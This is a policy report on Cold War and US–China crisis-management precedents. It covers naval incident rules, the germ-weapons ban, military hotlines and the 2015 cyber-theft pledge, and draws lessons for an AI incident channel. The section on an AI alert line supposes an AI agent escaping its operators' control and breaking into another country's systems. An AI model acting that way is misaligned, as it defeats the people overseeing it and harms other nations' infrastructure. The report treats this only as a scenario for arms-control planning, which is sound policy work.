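In the 1960s American and Soviet ships followed each other closely on the high seas, and their crews often tried to intimidate one another by cutting across the other ship's bow, training guns on it and shining searchlights at its bridge to blind the officers on watch. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

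The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The two sides negotiated in two rounds, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. William Smith's *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* credits the speed of the negotiations to the naval staffs, who kept the talks practical and out of the political limelight. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during Nixon's visit, and it took effect the same day.

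The rules concern how crews behave. Among other things:

- Ships that shadow another country's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, and must not light up their bridges.
- Pilots must take great care when approaching the other side's ships and must not practise attacks or perform stunts over them.
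- Each side must give mariners several days' notice of dangerous activities such as missile firings.
- Captains use an agreed set of signals, and each navy sends its complaints to the other through naval attachés.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement banned no weapons and did not stop the US and Soviet navies from spying on each other. It set no minimum distance between ships, because the two sides could not agree on one, and it did little about submerged submarines. A 1973 protocol extended some protection to civilian ships. The agreement also required the two navies to meet every year to review the past year's incidents. The meetings drew little publicity and were attended by officers who could recognise a dangerous manoeuvre, often working from photographs and logs. A captain who behaved recklessly could expect that an admiral would have to explain the incident to the other side within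 months.

Several things suggest the rules worked. American naval officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters after 1972. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the two fleets had well over a hundred vessels between them in the eastern Mediterranean, but their ships neither fought nor had a serious collision. The navies kept holding their reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983, when much other contact had broken down. They were still meeting in July 2019, as the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records, five years after Russia seized Crimea.

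The best-known counts of incidents are American and depend on what captains chose to report and what officials considered serious. Some of the decline would probably have happened without an agreement, because relations between the two countries were already improving in 1972 and the Soviet navy was becoming larger and more experienced, with more expensive ships of its own to protect.

The rules did not prevent deliberate confrontation either. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement applies only outside territorial waters, so each side could claim to have respected it. In April 2016 Russian aircraft repeatedly flew very close to the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. Two months later the navies held their yearly review, and close encounters continued. The head of the US Navy, Admiral John Richardson,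 told Stars and Stripes (2016) that the Americans had said at the meeting that such behaviour was "just not helpful". The agreement seems to have reduced accidents and bravado, but when a government wanted a confrontation, the rules mainly gave the other side an agreed standard to cite when it complained.

The United States later tried to reach similar understandings with China, with weaker results.

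### A ban on germ weapons without inspections

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The United States decided this without negotiation, after an internal government review found that the weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear arms and that poorer countries might one day copy them cheaply. The weapons were also unpredictable. Lewis (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that germ weapons are easy to create but hard to use, and that they can infect the attacker. The United States destroyed its stockpile in the few years after the announcement.

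Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, diplomats had usually dealt with them together with chemical weapons, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two until March 1971. By August, about four months later, the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva had submitted identical drafts of what became the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons.

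Each member of the Biological Weapons Convention promises never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose because laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines, and the same fermenters can produce vaccines or weapons. Lewis recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early proposals for control. Satellites, which could identify missile silos, could not distinguish a weapons plant from a pharmaceutical factory.

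The negotiators did not solve this problem. They left out inspections and dropped a British proposal for international investigation of alleged attacks. A government that suspected a breach could consult the accused country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members had a veto. Many Western officials accepted this because they had already decided the weapons were not worth having, so a Soviet breach seemed unlikely to put their countries at much of a disadvantage.

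### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the convention, started to expand its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but secretly worked for the military. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases and built factories able to produce them in enormous quantities. Former participants have said that many of them assumed the Americans were doing the same.

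On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores. People downwind began to fall ill within days, and at least 66 died. Most of the dead had lived or worked in a narrow strip stretching about four kilometres from the laboratory. Livestock died in villages much farther away. The United States asked for an explanation the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable because anthrax occurs naturally in the region. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led the team that mapped the victims and showed that the wind had carried the spores.

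Even a fatal leak in a large city, which American intelligence knew about within a year, did not settle the question while the Soviet government controlled access to the site and the medical records. The first full descriptions of the programme came from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, admitted that the military had caused the deaths, and he ordered an end to the weapons work. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed in the 1990s.

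The naval agreement had no inspectors either, but it held up much better than the biological weapons convention. A captain whose ship had nearly been rammed knew at once that the other side had broken the rules, had photographs to prove it, and could expect his own navy to respond in kind. Navies also had little to gain from breaking the rules. By contrast, a secret germ programme could run for almost twenty years before an outsider had proof, and those who ran it thought it might matter greatly in a war. The convention had no regular meeting of specialists like the navies' reviews or the Standing Consultative Commission, although such a meeting probably would not have made the Soviet military confess.

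The convention has done some good. It gave Yeltsin a clear legal standard to return to, and it now has 190 members, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Richard Guthrie argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the convention played a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading in the way many people feared. The weapons may also have failed to spread because, as Lewis points out, they are hard to use. The two explanations are difficult to separate, since most governments have had both reasons to avoid these weapons.

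### Verification, from the 2001 protocol to Trump's AI proposal

After the Soviet revelations, members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme and might expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and members did not agree to take up verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group.

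Then, on 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had stopped the protocol. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a specialist who has attended meetings on the convention for 29 years, gives a detailed account of the speech and what followed. Trump's remarks on the convention took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. In Geneva that December, the United States submitted no working paper to the group discussing verification. Instead, it held a lunchtime event where Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's head of arms control, suggested that AI might help governments fill in their voluntary declarations, flag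 worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his speech, without connecting it to AI.

Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could go through the declarations and other data much faster than human analysts. But a government with a secret programme will leave it out of its declarations, and software cannot inspect a closed laboratory. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found that experts on the convention were considerably enthusiastic about AI, but that none expected it to fill the gap by itself. It also argued that diplomats had concentrated on these technical objections and missed the political opening created when an American president called for verification after more than two decades of American opposition.

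The wider negotiations have come closer to a result than Trump's proposal has. By the end of August 2026, members had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report, including almost all of the passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group decides by consensus, so any member can still block the whole text. Russia prevented the members' annual meeting in December 2025 from adopting an agenda, and in August 2026 the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. The last session opens on 7 December 2026. The passages on verification set out only what members might discuss next, so any inspections would need a further agreement even if members approve the whole report.

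## US–China military crisis channels since 1998

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up a telephone line between their leaders, another between their defence ministries, and a yearly meeting on safety at sea. They have also agreed on two memoranda on how their forces should behave. Most of these arrangements work in quiet periods, but Chinese officials have often left American calls unanswered in emergencies and have cancelled the meetings several times after disputes over Taiwan. By early December 2026 neither government had reported signing the memorandum on crisis communications that China announced in September.

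### The 1998 agreements and the Hainan collision

In October 1994 an American aircraft carrier group tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and Chinese fighters flew out towards the American aircraft. Partly to avoid a repeat, the two countries' defence chiefs signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing in January 1998. It requires officers from both sides to meet once a year, with smaller working groups in between, to discuss how ships should communicate when they encounter each other and how to avoid accidents. Unlike the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972, it contains no rules of conduct.

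In April 1998 the United States and China agreed to install a secure telephone line between their leaders. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin used it the following month to discuss nuclear tests in South Asia. A year later, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week, and China suspended military contacts.

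On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The United States had protested about dangerous interceptions the previous December. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with its crew of 24. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, could not get a meeting with a senior Chinese diplomat until that evening. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after Prueher delivered a carefully worded letter of regret. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, complained afterwards that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose.

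蕃新聞's *東海、台海、南海緊張升溫 陸方改變態度將盡快簽署兩軍危機溝通與預防備忘錄* (2026), a commentary on a Taiwanese news site, says the crisis lasted as long as it did because the two sides had no way to communicate in real time. But the leaders' line was three years old by then, and the embassy could reach the Foreign Ministry by ordinary telephone. Chinese leaders probably had no agreed position in the first hours, and officials had little reason to pick up the phone before they knew what they could say. The maritime agreement proved useful only that September, when officers held a special meeting in Guam about the collision.

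### A defence telephone and two memoranda

The Pentagon asked for its own line for years before the two defence ministries agreed in February 2008 to set up the Defense Telephone Link. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, made the first call that April. Staff normally arrange calls in advance, so the link suits planned conversations better than emergencies. China suspended military contacts over American arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and again in January 2010.

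Meanwhile the encounters at sea were becoming more dangerous. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable, south of Hainan, and in December 2013 an American cruiser had to manoeuvre sharply to avoid a Chinese warship escorting China's first aircraft carrier. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced two memoranda in Beijing in November 2014:

- The memorandum on notification asks each side to tell the other about major developments in its military policy, such as new strategy papers, and provides for observers at exercises. Participation is voluntary. In 2015 the two sides added an annex on using the Defense Telephone Link to notify each other of a military crisis.
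- The memorandum on encounters contains rules for ships, and a 2015 annex extends them to aircraft. Crews should keep a safe distance, state their intentions by radio and avoid simulated attacks. The annex also asks aircrew to refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". The two militaries review how well they have followed the rules every year.

Both texts are political commitments, and neither limits where forces may go. The rules also left out coast guards and the fishing militia, which China uses to press many of its claims at sea. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur near the Spratly Islands, although both countries had accepted rules against such close approaches. A clearer text would not have helped, because the Decatur's captain could hardly have misread what the other ship was doing.

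One military channel did help in October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol, and later defended both calls before Congress. Li had good reason to answer, because Milley was offering reassurance and the dispute was not about Taiwan or a Chinese loss of face.

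The calls came as strategic communication between the two governments was failing. By January 2021 it "had almost entirely broken down", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Washington, too, has let channels lapse. Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that most of more than 90 channels between the two governments fell dormant during Trump's first term.

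### The suspension of 2022 and 2023

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China, which claims the island, held large exercises around it and fired ballistic missiles into nearby waters. On 5 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military talks: calls between regional commanders, the yearly policy talks between the defence ministries, and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. In the same announcement, it suspended cooperation on drugs, climate change and several other subjects.

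The ministry did not mention the leaders' line or the Defense Telephone Link, so both formally remained available, but this made little difference in practice. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed much of the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and the 2015 annex on crisis notification, though written for such moments, could not compel it to accept. A Chinese spokesman said that by shooting the balloon down, the United States had failed to create the "proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

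Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions over purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted Washington to lift the sanctions before Li met Austin. The two shook hands at a conference in Singapore in June 2023 but held no talks. That same weekend, a Chinese warship crossed about 150 yards in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

Xi removed Li in October 2023, so the sanctions on him were no longer an obstacle. On 15 November Xi and Joe Biden met near San Francisco and agreed to restore the three sets of talks, plus communication between senior military leaders. The armed forces' most senior officers spoke in December, the defence ministries held policy talks in January 2024, and the maritime meetings resumed in April. The agreement was fully in effect by September, ten months after the summit, when two regional commanders spoke.

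The effects of the break are hard to judge. No ships or aircraft collided while it lasted, and diplomats kept talking for most of that time. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft between the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2023, more than in the whole previous decade, but the increase began almost a year before Pelosi's trip. American officials reported fewer such interceptions after the November summit. Chinese pilots seem to have flown more carefully because they were told to, and the same political decision probably led to both the safer flying and the return of talks.

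The restored talks suffered a setback in November 2024, when China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in Laos. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described this as the first breakdown in a year. This time China did not cancel the lower-level meetings.

### Seat belts and speeding

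American officials of both parties have argued that military lines should always stay open, especially when relations are bad. Ships and aircraft from the two countries regularly meet in the western Pacific, and a captain or pilot can make a mistake. If that happens during a dispute, each government needs to learn quickly whether the other acted deliberately. On this view, a country that cuts off contact in protest increases the risk to itself as well.

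Many Chinese strategists question why American forces are there at all, since American aircraft regularly fly along China's coast but Chinese aircraft do not patrol off California. They argue that rules for safe encounters make it easier for the United States to continue operations that China wants to stop. American officials who have heard this argument often summarise it by comparing the rules to seat belts, which make drivers feel protected and so drive faster. Li put the case more bluntly in Singapore in 2023, saying that the best way to avoid incidents was for warships and fighters to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace.

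On this view, suspending talks is a legitimate signal. The United States wants the channels more than China does, so China can put pressure on it without using force by closing them. Some uncertainty may also make American commanders cautious. Chinese officials often add that the two countries must agree on political principles, especially about Taiwan, before they can make crisis arrangements.

The events of 2022 and 2023 give little support to the seat-belt argument, though it is reasonable in theory. American warships sailed through the Taiwan Strait three weeks after China cut the talks, and surveillance flights continued throughout. Washington apparently took no fewer risks without the talks. The suspension worked better as a signal, since American officials spent over a year publicly asking China to resume contact. But China did not win a promise to end visits to Taiwan or arms sales.

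Another explanation for unanswered calls has less to do with strategy. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party, and an officer who talks to the Americans during a crisis without clearance takes a serious personal risk. Chinese leaders prefer to establish the facts and agree on a line before anyone speaks. An American caller may therefore suspect a deliberate snub when the Chinese officer is waiting for instructions. Better procedures in any new channel could shorten that wait, but they would not prevent a deliberate snub.

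### The memorandum promised in September 2026

The present effort began on 31 October 2025, when Dong met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in Kuala Lumpur. Hegseth announced that they would set up military channels "to deconflict and deescalate" problems (Pritchett, 2025, *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit*). The two countries had already had a defence hotline for 17 years, so this was mostly a promise to use existing channels. In July 2026 a senior Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that the department was "actively repairing a once broken military-to-military channel" (Robson, 2026, in Stars and Stripes). At the same event the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, listed four red lines, including Taiwan, that Washington should not challenge.

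Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results from the Washington summit that followed. The last item is an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible". The White House left the memorandum off its own list, as 蕃新聞 points out. 蕃新聞 still expected it to be signed soon, because the American military had wanted better notification for years and China seemed to have changed its mind.

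Officials from the two defence ministries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They agreed on "the importance of advancing practical communication measures" and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which carries the Pentagon's account. The Pentagon calls the talks annual, but China's Defence Ministry counted these as the fourth, six years after the first. Later that month, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, said that the two sides were trying to agree before the Shenzhen summit on a memorandum to prevent military incidents, but that disputes inside the US administration were slowing them down. If that is right, Washington is now the hesitant side, as Beijing usually has been.

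The United States and China did not sign the memorandum at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. Officers from both countries met in Shanghai that week for their yearly maritime talks, where they reviewed the 2014 rules on encounters. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes their agenda in some detail but does not mention the memorandum. Neither government has published a draft, so nobody outside the talks can say whether the text would require either side to answer a call, or how it would differ from the 2015 annex, which already covers crisis notification.

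### What an AI alert line would need

The planned AI incident channel could have the same problem, and its users would have less time. A naval collision happens in one place and both sides can see the damage, but a faulty AI system could keep probing foreign networks or sending drones the wrong way while officials wait for permission to talk.

Staffing is the simplest part to fix. Each country would need an office with someone on duty day and night who can read the other's messages, and the government would have to let that person confirm receipt and pass on basic facts without asking the top leadership first. The United States and the Soviet Union opened centres of this kind in 1988 to exchange notices about missiles and nuclear forces. A named post with a deputy would survive a purge better than a friendship between two ministers, and China would now find it harder than usual to rely on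 personal contacts. BowerGroupAsia's *China-US Agreement Sets Framework but Leaves Key Decisions to November* notes that the Central Military Commission has shrunk to two members and that the new regional commanders have no experience of talks with Americans.

The two sides would also have to agree in advance which events call for a message. One model is the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which requires each government to notify the other at once of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects picked up by its missile warning systems. An AI list might include an armed drone that crosses a border without orders, a false alarm traced to software, and an AI agent that escapes its operators' control and breaks into the other country's systems. With a written list, officials would admit less by sending a warning, because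 a rule would require them to send it. The AI agent would be the hardest item to agree on, since a government caught hacking could claim that its software had acted alone.

Finally, the operators should test the line often. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have traditionally exchanged test messages every hour, which shows that the equipment works and that somebody is there. The US–China lines carry so little traffic that answering one is a political decision. If the two offices exchanged messages every day and rehearsed an invented incident a few times a year, a reply would have much less political meaning, and each side would notice the other's silence within hours.

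Beijing could still close such a line after the next dispute over Taiwan. That might be less likely if civilian technical agencies ran it, because military talks have been the first thing China suspends since 1999. But a civilian office would know very little about an army drone, although it could report a runaway commercial model.

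## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. The announcement came less than four weeks after the first reports that the United States was preparing sanctions. The agreement is the closest precedent for a US–China ban on a use of AI, because the leaders of two rival powers renounced one kind of hacking without any inspections. Detected break-ins by groups thought to be Chinese fell by about 90 per cent in the two years to mid-2016, but the fall had started more than a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise.

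### Indictments, stolen personnel files and the threat of sanctions

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, traced years of thefts from businesses to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. China called such accusations groundless. Obama raised the subject with Xi at a summit in California that June, just as Edward Snowden's leaks about American electronic spying were making it harder for the United States to complain.

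American officials responded by distinguishing commercial spying from other intelligence gathering. "All nations are involved in intelligence gathering," Attorney General Eric Holder told reporters in May 2014, according to eWeek's *Justice Department Charges Chinese Military Officers With Hacking*, but he said these hackers had used intelligence tools for commercial gain. Holder was announcing charges against five officers of Unit 61398, the first the United States had brought against a foreign state's personnel for this kind of hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and six victims: five companies and a steelworkers' union. Prosecutors alleged that one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with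 a state-owned Chinese company. They alleged that another built a "secret" database about the iron and steel industries for a state-owned enterprise.

The five officers were in China, out of reach of an American court. Beijing summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). The indictments therefore at first closed the channel through which the two governments might have discussed hacking.

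In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyber attacks, including those who profited from stolen trade secrets. Two months later the government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. They had taken background-check data on about 21.5 million people, and officials blamed China. By the US government's own distinction, this was ordinary espionage rather than commercial theft, and the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, spoke of it with some professional admiration. But the breach greatly increased the pressure on Obama to respond.

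On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016) describes the leak as timed to force action before Xi's visit in late September. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, was in Beijing at about the same time and apparently warned that the issue could spoil the summit.

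### Four days in Washington

Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo who oversaw China's police, courts and civilian security services. From 9 to 12 September, Meng met Rice, the director of the FBI, the secretary of homeland security and officials from several other departments, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). Someone described the talks as "ugly", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2015). Fortune (2015), citing anonymous sources, reported that the talks ended in an all-night session that produced "substantial agreement", and that officials shelved the sanctions to avoid overshadowing the visit.

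Meng was a better choice than a diplomat because the ministries that would have to investigate hackers answered to the commission he led, although the army, which employed the five indicted officers, did not answer to it.

Both sides then prepared the public for a deal. China's Foreign Ministry said that anyone who hacked from Chinese territory would be held accountable, and Chinese authorities arrested a few people they linked to the personnel-records breach. Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later the two presidents announced the deal. Christopher Painter, then the State Department's top cyber official, later said it had taken two years of pressure before China agreed to negotiate.

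### The promise and its gaps

The presidents did not sign a document, and each government published its own list of results. But the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contain the same sentence on hacking, because officials had negotiated the wording before the summit. The shared wording made the agreement firmer than the usual summit readouts.

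Under that sentence, neither government will use hacking to steal intellectual property, such as trade secrets and companies' other confidential information, or "knowingly support" others who do. The ban applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

Those words left a good deal of hacking alone:

- Espionage for the state remained acceptable, so the promise would not have covered the theft of the personnel records.
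- Defence contractors and makers of technology with both civilian and military uses were arguably still fair targets, as Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, point out, because a government could say it wanted their secrets for national security.
- A government that tolerated private hackers could deny that it had "knowingly" supported them.
- Neither list contains a promise to spare power grids and other critical infrastructure in peacetime, although Glaser and Vitello report one. Both lists merely welcome a UN experts' report from July 2015, which recommends a voluntary rule of that kind.

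China's list has a second, looser promise, in its section on technology trade, that states "should not" misappropriate intellectual property by any method to help their companies. This would also cover theft through a bribed employee.

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the agreement was weak because its ban depended on the purpose of an activity. An investigator can often establish that files left a company's network, but must also find out who received them and why before concluding that the theft violated the agreement. The agreement did not provide for inspections or penalties.

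The agreement was also easy for both governments to accept. The United States maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies, and Painter said later that it "didn't give up anything" because it could still impose sanctions. Xi had told the Wall Street Journal on 22 September that China did not steal commercial secrets "in any form", so China could promise not to steal them without admitting that it had been doing so. Within two years China had accepted similar language at the G20 and in agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada.

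### A dialogue about requests for help

The two governments set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime that would meet twice a year. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side. China's participants came from the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and from its internet regulator. The published list of Chinese participants did not include the army.

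The dialogue was meant mainly to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. An American complaint would thus arrive as a request for a police investigation, which a Chinese ministry could pursue without conceding that the state was involved. Officials could use the hotline to take a stalled request to a higher level, a much less ambitious purpose than warning of an attack in progress.

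At the first meeting, in Washington in December 2015, officials agreed on guidelines for the requests, planned a joint exercise for the following spring and settled procedures for the hotline. They met twice more in 2016. The Trump administration held one meeting under a new name in October 2017, where both sides repeated the 2015 promises. By July 2018 the talks had lapsed. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reports that James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had just heard from Chinese officials that senior Americans wanted to resume the talks.

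### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on compliance comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, from February 2013 to May 2016. Of these, 182 were at American organisations and 80 were in 25 other countries.

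FireEye's monthly count of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The steady decline began in mid-2014. The count dropped further in the summer of 2015, before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

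These figures have limits. They cover only the intrusions FireEye detected among its own customers and in its investigations. The monthly chart also appears to count a long intrusion in every month it lasted, so the line would fall if companies found and removed intruders faster, even if there were as many new break-ins as before. But FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to report that the threat was shrinking.

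Hacking of companies continued after the agreement. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye saw no data leave. One group kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016, using the same tools throughout. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. Such files could help an army or a commercial rival, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not tell which they were meant for without seeing how the thieves used them. Its head of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, told Fortune (2016) that it was also difficult to know whether intruders worked for the state.

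American officials disagreed about the early results too. In November 2015 the head of US counterintelligence, Bill Evanina, saw "no indication" of a change in Chinese behaviour, while anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese military had scaled back its commercial thefts.

### American accusations in 2017 and 2018

In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. In March 2018 Trump signed a memorandum, printed in the Federal Register (2018), stating that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks and theft from them. The memorandum was based on an investigation by the US trade representative, who reported that the thefts had continued despite the 2015 agreement. In the memorandum, Trump also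 ordered work on tariffs to begin.

The trade report was weak evidence of a breach. Its only specific example from after 2015 was the Boyusec case, and Painter told Mitchell that the report did not make clear whether the state was responsible. Lewis said in July 2018 that "most people" thought the deal was holding. The State Department would say only that it was monitoring China's adherence.

Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, made a stronger accusation in November. The Hill's *NSA official* quotes him as saying that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, and Bloomberg quotes him as saying that Chinese behaviour had eroded over the previous year. On 20 December the Justice Department charged two men who, it said, had worked with a branch of China's Ministry of State Security and had broken into firms that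 run other companies' computer systems, and through them into the clients' networks. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said that this violated the 2015 commitment, and several allied governments joined in the criticism.

Segal and Laskai suggest that the trade war may have revived the hacking. Beijing had made its promise in order to protect its relationship with Washington, and had less to gain from keeping it as tariffs rose and Washington blocked Chinese investment.

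### Why the break-ins fell

The decline began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The agreement may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards. Joyce said the deal had "a marked effect on how the Chinese were behaving", even while accusing China of violating it. His view deserves some weight because the NSA has sources that a security company lacks.

Fear of punishment fits the timing of the decline better. The decline began soon after the indictments of May 2014, and NDTV reports that it was sharpest in the months before the agreement, when sanctions were becoming a serious possibility. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, thought embarrassment over the indictments and Mandiant's 2013 report had also contributed.

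But Xi was also changing the Chinese system. In February 2014 he took charge of a new party body for internet security, and the anti-corruption campaign was pursuing officials who used state resources for their own ends. That campaign would have put army hackers at risk if they stole secrets for companies as a sideline. At the end of 2015 the army put its cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force. The force came too late to explain most of the decline, although officers may have become more cautious while they waited for the reorganisation. According to Cyware, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, said that the hackers had carried on but were "just hacking Chinese companies". His account suggests that domestic politics had redirected them.

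The least flattering explanation is that China became better at hiding its hacking. Segal and Laskai think Beijing may always have planned to move this work from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and used the agreement to win diplomatic credit for the move. The December 2018 charges offer some support, since prosecutors dated that campaign to about 2014, the year FireEye's count began to fall.

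FireEye's count rules out the simplest explanation, that two presidents made a promise and the hacking then stopped, but it can't settle which of the other explanations is right, because the indictments and Xi's reforms both came in the first half of 2014. If American threats were the main cause, break-ins should have fallen more in the United States than in countries that made no threats. FireEye reported an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries, but 80 cases spread over 25 countries are too few for a useful comparison. Segal and Laskai add that Chinese attacks increased in Southeast Asia in 2015, which suggests diplomatic calculation. Most likely, pressure and domestic reform together reduced the visible hacking, and the agreement prolonged the lull for a year or two.

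### China's account and the present accusations

Beijing says it has kept the agreement because it never stole commercial secrets. After the December 2015 dialogue, Xinhua reported that the breach of the American personnel records had "turned out to be a criminal case" and that the Chinese state had not sponsored it. Washington did not comment. China's Foreign Ministry also rejected the December 2018 charges as fabricated. Because China denied any past theft, officials could discuss individual crimes but had no agreed baseline for measuring improvement.

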